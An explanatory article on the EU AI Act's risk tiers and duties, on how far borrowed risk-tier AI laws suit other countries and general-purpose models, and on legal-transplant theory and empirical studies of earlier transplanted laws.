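# Borrowed risk-tier AI laws and general-purpose frontier models

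## How risk-tier AI laws work

A risk-tier AI law sorts AI systems into classes by how dangerous lawmakers presume they are, and sets duties for each class. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the best-known example and the first law to regulate AI across nearly the whole economy. It assigns systems to tiers mainly by what people use them for, so it imposes heavy duties on software that scores exam papers or loan applicants and almost none on spam filters. Legislators in South Korea, Vietnam, Brazil, Canada and other countries have enacted or drafted laws with similar tiers, some while the EU was still negotiating its Act.

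These laws are spreading at a time when the most capable AI models have no fixed use. The same model can summarise a contract, write software and rank job applicants, and the company that trained it cannot list in advance everything its customers will ask it to do. It is therefore uncertain whether a law based on uses can govern such a model, and even less certain whether it can do so in a country that borrowed the law. Any answer has to start from the European original, because other countries chose whether to copy its tiers and the institutions behind them.

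### The tiers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amended and adopted it over the next three years. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The Commission's *AI Act* page shows a pyramid of four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, instead use a traffic light, with red for banned practices, yellow for regulated ones and green for the rest. They treat the transparency duties of the "limited" level separately. This is probably more accurate, since one system can fall under several headings at once. For instance, a chatbot that decides welfare claims is high-risk and must also make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine.

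The Act's highest risk tier consists of banned practices, nine by the Commission's count. They include social scoring, some forms of predicting whether a person will commit a crime, inferring emotions at work or in schools, and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. Kaminski and Selbst trace most of the list to particular news stories (the scraping ban, for example, to the company Clearview AI). Some of the bans are narrow. The ban on police using live face recognition in public spaces, for example, still lets them use it to look for victims, to avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find people suspected of certain serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a court or an independent authority. Most other biometric identification, including the analysis of recorded footage, falls into the high-risk tier. A company that breaks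 a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its annual revenue, whichever is higher.

The newest ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The European Union introduced it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A company breaks the rule if it sells a system made for this purpose, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Unusually, the ban can therefore apply because of what a system is able to do, whatever purpose its maker offers it for.

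Transparency duties apply to systems that could mislead people or operate on them without their knowledge. Providers must design chatbots so that users know they are talking to a machine, and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. The same rule applies, with some exceptions, to AI-generated text on matters of public concern. People also have a right to know when an emotion-recognition or biometric categorisation system is being used on them.

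For all other AI systems, the tiers require only that companies take some measures to support AI literacy among their staff, a duty that the 2026 amendments softened. Companies may also sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

Most of the Act's text concerns the high-risk tier. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which *Article 3* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of that use. Regulators determine this purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

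A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces both definitions in its guidance to companies. Kaminski and Selbst observe that the definitions are based on a picture of AI in which one party develops a system and another uses it for a particular purpose.

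The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the classification rule, which opens two routes into the tier. The product route has a pair of conditions, and a system must meet both:

- It is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the EU safety laws listed in an annex to the Act. These include the laws on toys, lifts and medical devices.
- The safety law in question requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product. A conformity assessment is a check, before sale or use, that a product meets its legal requirements, and "third-party" means that an outside body carries it out.

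AI that forms part of a surgical robot is a typical example of a safety component. The European Union's 2026 amendments narrowed the definition to parts that are meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that only makes a lift more efficient does not qualify unless a malfunction could hurt someone. The amendments also moved industrial machinery out of the AI Act's main regime, so the requirements for AI in machines will come from the machinery law instead.

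The list route relies on Annex III of the Act, which names particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and vocational training, employment, access to essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The Commission can add a use by delegated act, which is quicker than ordinary legislation, if the use falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. Covering a danger outside these areas requires Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

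A system on the list can still escape the tier if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The exception is open to a system that does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work a human has already completed;
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment or influencing it without proper human review;
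- prepares the ground for an assessment that someone else will make.

Despite these exceptions, a system whose use is on the list always counts as high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling broadly means automatically evaluating people's personal characteristics from data about them.

The provider decides whether an exception applies. No authority reviews the decision beforehand, but the provider must document its reasoning, hand it over on request and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments kept the registration requirement, which an early proposal would have dropped, but reduced the information required. Kaminski and Selbst call the exception a significant potential loophole and expect it to encourage companies to place a human in the process, "whether authentically or performatively", to avoid the high-risk duties.

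### From classification to duties: a CV-screening tool

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant against a job description and passes the twenty best to a recruiter. A public hospital buys it to hire nurses. The company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

No ban applies to the tool as described, although a version that watched video interviews for signs of anxiety would probably fall under the prohibition on inferring emotions at work. The product route doesn't apply either, because no EU product safety law covers recruitment software. The remaining route is the list in Annex III, which includes systems for recruiting or selecting people. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's account of the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, this covers analysing and filtering applications and screening CVs. The European Commission's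 *Employment* page explains that such systems are listed because they may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination.

The company is unlikely to qualify for the exception by arguing that its tool only prepares a decision that the recruiter takes. In guidelines put out for consultation in May 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the European Commission gives the example of software that matches candidates to vacancies. The Commission denies it the exception because its recommendations directly affect which candidates reach an employer. A tool that scores individual applicants from their personal data is also profiling them, which is enough to rule out the exception. The profiling rule is in the Act itself, while the guidelines address how companies should interpret the Act.

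The company now has all the duties of a provider, although they bind it only from December 2027 because the high-risk rules were postponed. Kaminski and Selbst describe each duty. The company must run a risk-management system throughout the tool's life, identifying what could go wrong in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reducing the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level. Its training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. It must also draw up technical documentation, build in automatic logging, make the tool appropriately accurate, and design it so that a person can oversee it.

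Many of these requirements refer to the system's intended purpose. Data on past hires at engineering firms might be suitable for selecting engineers but not nurses, so nobody can say whether the data are representative without knowing what the tool is for. Testing must also show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose.

Before selling the tool, the company carries out its own conformity assessment. For every listed system except biometric ones, the provider checks its quality-management system, documentation and plan for monitoring the product after sale, then declares that the system complies. Biometric providers may do the same only if they follow published standards; otherwise they need an outside assessor. Systems on the product route follow the procedure in their product law. Kaminski and Selbst describe outside assessment as compulsory there, but the European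 Union's 2026 text clarifies that a manufacturer need not choose it merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the product law lets manufacturers that follow harmonised standards assess themselves, they can still do so, provided they also apply standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements.

After the assessment, the company registers the tool and affixes the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. It may then sell the tool anywhere in the EU. The company must keep the paperwork for ten years, monitor how the tool performs, and fix, withdraw or recall the tool if it stops complying.

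The hospital has fewer duties. It must follow the company's instructions for the tool, assign a trained person with real authority to oversee it, make sure the data it enters are relevant, and keep the logs, typically for at least six months. It must tell its workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system into the workplace, and tell applicants when such a system played a part in a decision about them. In some cases, an applicant may demand an explanation. Because the hospital is a public body, it must also assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before first use. After a serious incident, it must stop using the tool and alert the company and the authorities.

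### Product-safety law and its institutions

Most of these steps already apply to products such as lifts. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) found that much of the proposal's wording came from a 2008 decision that serves as a template for European product-safety laws. The system behind that template, now called the New Legislative Framework, dates from 1985. Legislators write broad "essential requirements", the manufacturer shows that its product meets them and adds the CE mark, and the product can then move freely within the EU. Manufacturers do the checking because they are thought to know the design best. By contrast, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note, a public authority assesses a medicine before anyone may sell it.

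This inheritance explains some features that look odd in a law about fundamental rights. According to the opening recital of the text published at adoption (Council of the EU, 2024), the Act is meant to improve the functioning of the internal market through uniform rules. A country that is not merging several national markets lacks that reason for the design. The Act also gives injured people no right to sue under it and leaves most individual remedies to other European laws, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation. Kaminski and Selbst find it strange that a law partly about rights measures risk by probability and severity, when rights violations are often impossible to quantify, and that it lets companies certify themselves in the very areas where rights are at stake. The criticism is fair, but it is weaker inside the EU, where data-protection authorities and courts already enforce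 those rights, than in a country without such enforcement.

The design also presupposes several kinds of institution:

- **Standards bodies.** Phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" mean little until someone turns them into technical specifications. That work falls to private European organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC. When the EU publishes a reference to one of their standards in its Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it enjoys a legal presumption of compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared by then.
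- **Notified bodies.** These are the outside assessors, usually private firms. A public authority in each member state checks their competence and notifies them to the Commission.
- **Market surveillance authorities.** Each member state names at least one authority to police products already on sale. It can demand documents and training data, order corrections, and take a system off the market.

European states have filled the last of these roles in different ways. Finland's 2024 draft legislation assigned it to ten existing authorities, with the transport and communications agency as the contact point. An Italian proposal named the national cybersecurity agency, and Luxembourg chose its data-protection authority. Kaminski and Selbst expect enforcement to vary as a result, because an inspectorate used to checking equipment has little experience judging discrimination. This may be difficult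 even for European states, which have decades of shared product law, and a country that adopts the tiers without its own standards bodies or assessors has more to build. Kaminski and Selbst consider the Act poorly designed for adoption in other countries.

### General-purpose and frontier models

A risk-tier law is written for products with a particular purpose, but a general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. The European Parliament's briefing gives OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. The Act distinguishes the model from the AI system around it. Under the Act, a model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface.

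Frontier models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time. The Act does not use the term. Its nearest equivalent is "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Both definitions are relative to other models, so a model that qualifies at release may no longer qualify a year later, even if it has not changed.

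The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, and Kaminski and Selbst attribute the addition to alarm over the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Work on the provisions probably began earlier, because on 6 December 2022, six days after the release, the Council announced a position that already included provisions on general-purpose AI. The drafters kept the existing tiers and added the new provisions alongside them. All providers of general-purpose models have certain duties, mainly documentation, and providers of the most capable models have more. The chapter does not require conformity assessment, and the AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises compliance in place of the national authorities.

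The Act therefore regulates systems by the risk of their use and models by their capabilities. If the CV-screening company builds its tool on a model from OpenAI or Mistral, the company remains responsible for the high-risk tool, while the model's developer answers to the AI Office for the model. Kaminski and Selbst read the Act as placing a general-purpose chatbot in none of the three main tiers, even if a recruiter could use it to screen CVs, unless someone turns it into a system for one of the listed uses.

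## What legal theory predicts about borrowed laws

Kaminski and Selbst's doubt that the AI Act suits other countries is part of an older dispute in comparative law about legal transplants. A legal transplant is a rule or body of rules that one legal system (the recipient) takes from another (the donor). Since 1974, scholars have disagreed over whether such transfers are easy, risky or, strictly speaking, impossible. Each position leads to different expectations about what a legislature gets when it copies a set of risk tiers.

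The German work *Rechtstransplantate als Instrument der Rechtsreform und Transformation* recounts how two scholars brought the transplant metaphor into the debate within months of each other. Alan Watson was a legal historian then at Edinburgh, and Otto Kahn-Freund was a German-born labour lawyer who had been professor of comparative law at Oxford. They drew nearly opposite lessons from the metaphor.

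### Borrowing as the ordinary source of law

In *Legal Transplants*, Watson (1974) argued that most legal change comes from copying, rejecting the belief that a society's laws grow out of that society. His evidence was the history of private law, above all European countries' adoption of Roman law many centuries after the society that produced it had disappeared. As a smaller example, he traced rules on married couples' property from the Visigoths to Spain, then to California, and then to other western states.

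In a later chapter, also called *Legal Transplants*, Watson gives a blunt reason for this copying: "It saves them from thinking!" Borrowing spares the people who draft laws effort, so they do it even when the result serves neither society at large nor its rulers. In *Legal Irritants*, the sociologist of law Teubner (1998) points to professional habit as another reason in Watson's work. Lawyers argue from precedent and authority, and a foreign rule already has some authority.

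Watson's thesis has two limits when applied to AI laws. First, its evidence comes from private law, such as sale, property and marriage, while AI laws are mostly public regulation. Teubner points to William Ewald's research on the American Revolution, which broadly supported Watson on private law but contradicted him on public law, where politics changed the rules directly. Second, Watson counted rules, and thought comparative lawyers should care about whether similar rules exist, not how they operate in society. His thesis about borrowing would still be correct if thirty countries enacted the EU's tiers and none enforced them.

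### Kidneys and carburettors

*On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (Kahn-Freund, 1974) addresses law reformers, who need to know whether a copied rule will work. It compares copying a rule to replacing a part. A surgeon who transplants a kidney must ask whether the body will reject it, while a mechanic who replaces a carburettor only has to fit it properly. Kahn-Freund places every legal rule somewhere between these two cases, with rules on a shipowner's liability for cargo close to the carburettor and rules that distribute power, such as those on courts and procedure, close to the kidney.

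In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu wrote that it would be a great coincidence if one nation's laws suited another, because nations differ in climate, soil, religion, customs and form of government, among other things. Kahn-Freund argued that industrial society had weakened most of these obstacles but that the political ones had grown. He pointed to the differences between dictatorships and democracies and between presidential and parliamentary government, and especially to the influence of organised groups such as unions, employers and churches. A reformer should therefore ask whether a foreign rule depends on a distribution of power that exists only in its home country.

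England took even details of its 1969 divorce reform from Australia and New Zealand, although one would expect divorce rules to be deeply rooted in local morals. Ireland's constitution, by contrast, then still prohibited divorce, which Kahn-Freund attributed to the political power of the Catholic hierarchy. Liberals brought the English jury to France and Germany in the nineteenth century, but the legal profession there hated it, and both countries eventually replaced it with mixed panels of judges and jurors.

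Kahn-Freund's main example was Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971, which was still in force when he spoke. Its protection against unfair dismissal came from German law by way of an international recommendation, but Parliament weakened it. A German court could order an employer to take the worker back, while a British worker could win only compensation. Kahn-Freund thought protections for individual workers transfer fairly well between countries. But most of the Act dealt with unions, and much of that part came from the United States. An American collective agreement was normally a formal document covering one plant, which a court could interpret as a contract, whereas a British one was often a resolution of a standing committee, worded for insiders as part of a continuing negotiation. The Act also had a court decide which union an employer should recognise. Kahn-Freund considered this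 a policy decision, for which a British government ought to answer to Parliament.

He expected these parts to fail. Parliament repealed the Act in 1974 but kept the protection against unfair dismissal, which roughly matches the division he had drawn. The repeal is not a clean test of his prediction, because it followed a change of government and the unions had fought the Act from the start. The unions' opposition does fit his argument, though, which was about the power of organised groups.

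Watson replied in 1976 that a reformer is only looking for a usable idea. He argued that knowing the donor's politics may help, but that borrowing can succeed even when the borrower knows nothing about the society that produced the rule. This is plausible for a rule on the sale of goods, which courts can adjust over generations, but less so for a regulatory statute that has to work within a few years. A duty to label deepfakes is probably near the carburettor end of Kahn-Freund's scale, while the EU's system of private standards bodies, outside assessors and market surveillance authorities is much closer to the kidney end.

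### Whether meaning can travel

Watson and Kahn-Freund both assumed that a rule can move from one country to another. Legrand denies this in *A impossibilidade de “transplantes jurídicos”*, the Portuguese translation of a 1997 English essay.

Legrand's argument depends on his view that a rule consists of words and the meaning that a community of interpreters gives them. Suppose the donor's rule has words *a* and meaning *x*. Lawyers in the recipient country have a different education and different habits of argument, many of them formed before they studied law, so they will read words *a* with meaning *y*. The recipient then has a new rule with the same words. In a sentence that Teubner quotes, Legrand writes that a rule's meaning "does not survive the journey from one legal culture to another".

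One of his examples is the English case *O'Reilly v Mackman* (1982), in which the House of Lords, then the highest court, required people bringing public-law claims to use a special procedure. The line between public and private law had become important in nineteenth-century France, which had inquisitorial courts, a distinct state administration, and independent judges with administrative expertise. England had none of these, and its lawyers were left arguing over which cases belonged on which side of the line and whether to draw it at all.

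Watson answered that he had never expected a transplanted rule to stay the same in another country. He said countries borrow rules, institutions, concepts and structures, not the spirit of a legal system, and that a shared text may bring legal thinking in different countries closer together. He also complained that Legrand neglected legal history. Teubner similarly objects that Western countries have transferred many institutions quickly and smoothly, which Legrand cannot explain. Legrand admits, when he discusses Watson's examples from Roman, French and Prussian law, that he is arguing ahead of the empirical evidence.

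Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If a rule includes everything its interpreters bring to it, no rule can move from one country to another, and no evidence about AI laws could show otherwise. Evidence could test the weaker claim that officials in two countries will read the same words differently enough to change who has to comply. Phrases in the AI Act such as "acceptable" risk and an "appropriate" level of accuracy leave plenty of room for different readings.

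### The imported rule as an irritant

Teubner thinks the metaphor of a legal transplant is misleading. A body accepts or rejects a transplanted organ, but the organ stays the same either way. He proposes the term "legal irritant" instead. A foreign rule disturbs both the law around it and the part of society that law regulates. Each reacts in its own way, and their reactions change the rule.

The strength of the reaction to a borrowed rule depends on what the rule is connected to. Some areas of law have only loose contact with the rest of society, mainly through disputes that reach a court. A rule can enter such an area fairly easily, although local lawyers will still reinterpret it. In other areas, legal rules have developed together with a particular activity, such as finance or the setting of technical standards. Teubner calls this tight coupling. A legislature can import the rules in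 these areas, but businesses will not reorganise themselves to match.

He tests the idea on good faith. A 1993 European directive treats a consumer contract term as unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Britain implemented the directive in 1994. British judges had been hostile to the concept of good faith. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords had called a duty to negotiate in good faith "unworkable in practice".

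German courts, by contrast, had spent most of the century building an elaborate doctrine of good faith. They used it to add duties to contracts, to limit how parties used their contractual rights, and to rewrite contracts when circumstances changed drastically. Teubner connects this doctrine to the German economy, in which banks finance companies for the long term, firms cooperate with their suppliers and employees, and business associations coordinate markets through technical standards and standard contracts. Duties of loyalty and cooperation reduce the risks of relying on partners so heavily. The British economy had shorter-term finance, weaker unions and stronger competition between firms, and its business associations played no comparable role. He therefore expected British judges to use good faith mainly as a prohibition, to restrain powerful companies.

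Teubner was making a forecast, and he presents some of it as a guess. The House of Lords later interpreted the phrase in *Director General of Fair Trading v First National Bank* (2001), where Lord Bingham took it to require fair and open dealing. The British courts had neither rejected the concept nor adopted the German system. This fits Teubner's account, though one case can't show that differences between the two economies were the reason.

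He also believes that Kahn-Freund overestimated the importance of politics because of the Cold War, and that differences between capitalist economies now matter more. That is relevant to the AI Act because its requirements are broad phrases, rather like good faith, and the EU leaves its standards bodies to define what they require. In a country without such bodies, a ministry, regulator or court will have to define them, and the same phrase may well impose a different duty.

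### Why legislatures borrow

These theories deal more with what happens to a borrowed law than with why a legislature wanted it. Jonathan Miller's *A Typology of Legal Transplants* (2003) sorts transplants by motive, using examples from Argentina.

The simplest motive is to save time and money. A drafter with a new problem and little time takes a solution from abroad, much as Watson described. The second is pressure from a foreign government, lender or trading partner that makes the law a condition of something the recipient wants. Miller's third type depends on local "entrepreneurs", his term for people or groups who have invested in learning a foreign model and benefit if their country adopts it. They might be academics, officials, campaigners or consultants. The last motive is legitimacy, because the model's prestige lends authority to the new law and to the government that enacts it.

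Real cases usually mix these motives, but each suggests a different weakness. A drafter who wants to save time has little reason to adapt the text. A government that legislates under pressure may lose interest when the pressure stops. An entrepreneur defends the law at home, so its future depends on how much influence that person or group keeps. A government seeking legitimacy gets much of the benefit as soon as it enacts the law, before anyone has spent money on enforcement.

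A law that a country copies for prestige can still be effective. Argentina's 1853 constitution closely followed that of the United States, and for decades Argentine judges treated American precedents as authority. The prestige of the American model gave them a reason to take the text seriously.

### Bradford's two routes from Brussels

The spread of EU law has a further explanation. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels Effect" for the EU's ability to spread its rules abroad without treaties or coercion, and set out the theory in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). In the *de facto* form, companies follow EU rules worldwide because this is cheaper or simpler than running two versions of a product, so the rules spread without any foreign legislature acting. In the *de jure* form, other countries enact similar rules. They may do so because companies that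 already comply lobby for them, hoping to put domestic competitors under the same burden.

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, apply Bradford's five conditions to the AI Act:

- The market must be too large for companies to give up. They consider this condition met. In May 2023 the head of OpenAI suggested that the company might leave the EU over the Act, and took it back within the week.
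- The regulator must have the capacity to write and enforce demanding rules. The EU had expert advice and decades of experience with product safety.
- The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, so that a company that meets them also meets the others. This is true of the bans, of the rules for the most capable models, and of the high-risk duties on matters that product-safety methods cover, but not of the rest.
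- The target must be inelastic, which means that companies can't escape the rules by moving. The Act reaches foreign providers if the output of their systems is used in the EU. Inside the Act there is more room for escape, since a provider can decide that its own system is not high-risk.
- Production must be non-divisible, so that a separate European version is impractical or too expensive. A company can easily keep selling a banned system outside the EU, and software made to order for a public authority is separate anyway. It is much harder to maintain two versions of a large model on which thousands of other products depend.

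Almada and Radu conclude that the market effect will be limited, and strongest for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission estimated that only 5 to 15 percent of AI systems would be high-risk, so even a strong effect would not reach most systems. Because the high-risk duties have since been postponed, companies have less reason to adopt them anywhere.

The two forms can also occur separately. Bradford's conditions mostly describe companies' incentives, and a parliament may copy the Act for any of Miller's reasons even where those incentives are weak. The Act's rules can also spread through negotiation. In November 2022 the EU's member states authorised the Commission to negotiate a Council of Europe treaty on AI, and their draft instructions called for a treaty fully compatible with the Act.

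### How well product-safety law travels

The legislative form matters most for borrowed tiers, and here the Act's origin in product safety may be a disadvantage. There are two versions of this argument.

Almada and Radu worry that the EU's AI Act will succeed in spreading and carry its weaknesses to other countries, which they call the Brussels side effect. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it used internal-market law and the methods of product safety. Like Kaminski and Selbst, Almada and Radu doubt that these methods are suited to protecting rights, and they add that harm can build up from many practices that each do little damage. Most other countries can protect rights directly, but a legislature short of technical expertise may copy the European design anyway, including a compromise it didn't need to make. Companies may also spread the weakness if they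 and their customers assume that a system that meets the technical standard must also respect people's rights.

Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, expects the EU AI Act to have less influence abroad than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, which legislators around the world have used as a template. The main obstacles he sees are that the Act relies on institutions particular to the EU and that its content reflects political bargains struck there. Its complexity adds to the difficulty, because its 113 articles and 13 annexes set up a network of EU bodies, national regulators and private organisations that few countries could reproduce.

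Almada notes that European product rules have influenced manufacturers and legislators in many countries, so product-safety law does not always transfer badly. The difficulty probably depends on whether a company or a state is borrowing the rules. A manufacturer in Seoul or São Paulo can follow a European standard and pay a European assessor without any change in its own country's law. A parliament that wants the same result has to create its own standards and assessors, or recognise the European ones. Data-protection law is also demanding, but a country can start with one regulator and a set of rights that people can invoke.

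### Five predictions

Several of these claims are specific enough to test against AI laws. Statistical studies of earlier transplants also provide evidence on some of them, but less directly.

1. Recipients will copy the tiers and the lists of uses without the institutions that support them. This follows from Kahn-Freund and Almada. It would count against the prediction if several recipients had technical standards, competent assessors and staffed authorities in place by the time their high-risk duties began to apply.

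2. Where legislatures do change the European text, they will change the parts that distribute power, such as who enforces the law, how large the fines are and which public bodies are exempt. Definitions and lists of uses should survive with fewer changes. The opposite pattern, with European-style supervision attached to a heavily rewritten list, would be evidence against Kahn-Freund.

3. Identical words will acquire different meanings, as Legrand and Teubner would expect, so that the same CV-screening tool is high-risk in one country and not in another whose statute uses the same phrase. If regulators and courts in different countries regularly reached the same classification, and cited one another in doing so, Watson's belief that shared texts bring legal thinking together would look better.

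4. Governments that copy the tiers for legitimacy will enforce them weakly, with long grace periods, low fines and few investigations. Well-funded enforcement against important domestic companies, or against the government's own agencies, would count against this. The evidence of motive has to come from debates and drafting records before enactment, because inferring the motive from weak enforcement would make the prediction true by definition.

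5. Companies will apply EU rules worldwide to products that are expensive to split, mainly general-purpose models, and will confine them to Europe elsewhere. The prediction fails if providers of hiring or credit-scoring software carry out the full high-risk duties in countries that don't require them, or if model developers routinely maintain a separate European version.

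## What earlier borrowed laws show

Borrowed AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured how well they work. But countries have copied commercial codes, company statutes and privacy laws from one another for about two centuries, and researchers have studied how well some of those laws worked.

### The transplant effect

*Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2003) tested whether the way a country first received its law still affects how well its legal institutions work. It responded to Rafael La Porta and colleagues, who had sorted countries into legal families (English common law, and French, German and Scandinavian civil law) and found that common-law countries gave investors the best protection on paper. Some economists concluded that a poor country should copy the code of the right family. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard used the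 same 49 non-socialist countries to test whether the manner of copying mattered more than the legal family.

The study coded ten countries as origins, meaning that they had developed their legal order mainly at home: Austria, Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United States and the four Nordic countries in the sample. The other 39 were transplants. A transplant was "receptive" if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions, or if its population already knew the law's basic principles. Japan counted as receptive because its drafters worked through French models, settled on a German one and left room in the civil code for local custom. Australia and Canada also counted, because settlers had brought English law with them.

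Of the countries that borrowed laws, 11 were classed as receptive and 28 as unreceptive. Colombia, one of the unreceptive countries, copied Spain's 1829 commercial code almost blindly. Its legislature removed a rule requiring state approval for new corporations and left no record of why. Decades later, when most other countries had relaxed the rule, Colombia brought it back from a Chilean model.

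Their outcome measure was "legality", the effectiveness of legal institutions. They combined five ratings from 1980 to 1995, each on a scale from zero to ten: the efficiency of the judiciary, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, a low risk of expropriation, and a low risk of broken contracts. They weighted the ratings using principal components analysis, which finds the combination of measures that captures the most variation between countries. The index ranged from about 8.5 to 21.9.

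After controlling for legal family and membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), Berkowitz and colleagues found that unreceptive transplants scored about three points lower, or 70 percent of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores are spread). Receptive transplants did as well as origins. Belonging to the French legal family lowered the score by 48 percent of a standard deviation. When they repeated the test with different ratings from 1997–98, the effect of unreceptive borrowing was 87 percent and that of French legal family was 35 percent. They call the loss from unreceptive borrowing the transplant effect.

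The wording of the laws does not explain the difference. On La Porta's scales, unreceptive transplants had weaker shareholder protection than receptive ones (2.9 against 3.3) and stronger creditor protection (2.6 against 1.9), but neither gap was statistically significant. Countries with similar rules on paper had courts and officials of very different quality, which is a reason not to judge a borrowed AI law by how closely it matches the European text.

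### Objections to the coding and the causal claim

The coding reduces each country's long and complicated history to two yes-or-no answers. The results barely changed when Berkowitz and colleagues recoded the most doubtful cases, treating Mexico, Portugal and Spain as half receptive, and Finland, Norway and the United States as receptive transplants instead of origins.

A more serious difficulty is that the study counts only six countries as having adapted the law. Two of those, Italy and the Netherlands, were also familiar with it, so the evidence for adaptation alone comes from Argentina, Chile, Israel and Japan. Adaptation is also the part a legislature can control, since it can rewrite a bill but cannot quickly make its lawyers familiar with the donor country's law.

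The causal claim is also open to doubt. Australia, Canada and New Zealand were familiar with English law because of mass European settlement, which brought much else besides, and many of the unreceptive transplants were colonies whose rulers imposed more than a legal code. Either history could affect courts a century later. OECD membership further complicates the comparison, since only 4 of the 28 unreceptive transplants were members at the start of 1994, compared with 18 of the other 21 countries. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that unreceptive borrowing may have kept countries out. If so, controlling for membership hides part of the effect, but the overlap also makes it hard to separate the effect from other advantages that members shared.

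The mechanism Berkowitz and colleagues propose also applies to AI laws. They argue that people use a law and demand institutions to enforce it when they understand what it is for, so they advise borrowing from a country with a similar legal heritage or investing heavily in training beforehand. Their study can't be used to forecast how particular AI laws will turn out. It classifies Brazil, Peru and South Korea as unreceptive and Canada as receptive, and it doesn't include Vietnam. South Korea's classification reflects Japan's imposition of its legal codes on colonial Korea, although Japan is classified as receptive for its own adoption of those codes. That history is little guide to how South Korean regulators work today.

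### Enacting a law and enforcing it

Research on insider trading offers a closer comparison to an AI law because it follows a single kind of statute. *The World Price of Insider Trading* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002) found that 87 of the 103 countries that then had stock markets had banned insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone for it. The estimated cost of equity, which is the return investors demand for holding a country's shares, did not change when a country introduced a ban but fell significantly after the first prosecution.

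A government that starts prosecuting may also be improving its markets in other ways, and control variables only partly account for this. Still, the lack of any change after enactment is hard to reconcile with the idea that a statute alone reassures investors. Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009) later noted that bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund were urging countries to adopt securities laws. They list possible reasons for poor enforcement, including a lack of political will, underfunded regulators, a high burden of proof and unfriendly courts.

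Enforcement can also come late. Before 1990, 34 countries had insider trading laws, and 9 of them, about a quarter, had enforced those laws. By the time of the study, the share had risen to 44 percent. A lack of penalties in the first year or two of an AI law would therefore be weak evidence that its government never meant to enforce it.

### Company law in Russia and Japan

Russia privatised most of its large state enterprises in the early 1990s and then needed a company law. Kraakman and Black (1996), in *A Self-Enforcing Model of Corporate Law*, describe the model statute they helped to develop, which became the basis of Russia's law on joint-stock companies. They thought importing a developed country's statute was inappropriate because emerging economies lacked the courts, markets and business culture that such statutes rely on. They combined devices that would let large outside shareholders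 protect themselves with as little help from judges as possible.

One of these devices was cumulative voting, which some American states had long used. If a company elects nine directors by ordinary voting, an owner with 51 percent of the shares can choose all nine. Under cumulative voting, each share carries nine votes, which its holder may give to a single candidate, so anyone with slightly more than 10 percent can secure a seat. The statute also required both the board and the shareholders to approve transactions in which insiders had a personal interest.

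The drafters had provided for weak courts, but Russia also lacked honest officials and any effective control on self-dealing, in which managers or controlling owners use a company's assets to enrich themselves. Cumulative voting can't protect a shareholder if the company refuses to count the votes and no court will force it to. According to Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000), in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, the government sold control of its largest enterprises cheaply to "crooks", who stripped them of assets and used the proceeds to corrupt officials and block reforms. All three had supported rapid privatisation, but they concluded that its success with large firms depends on institutions that can control self-dealing.

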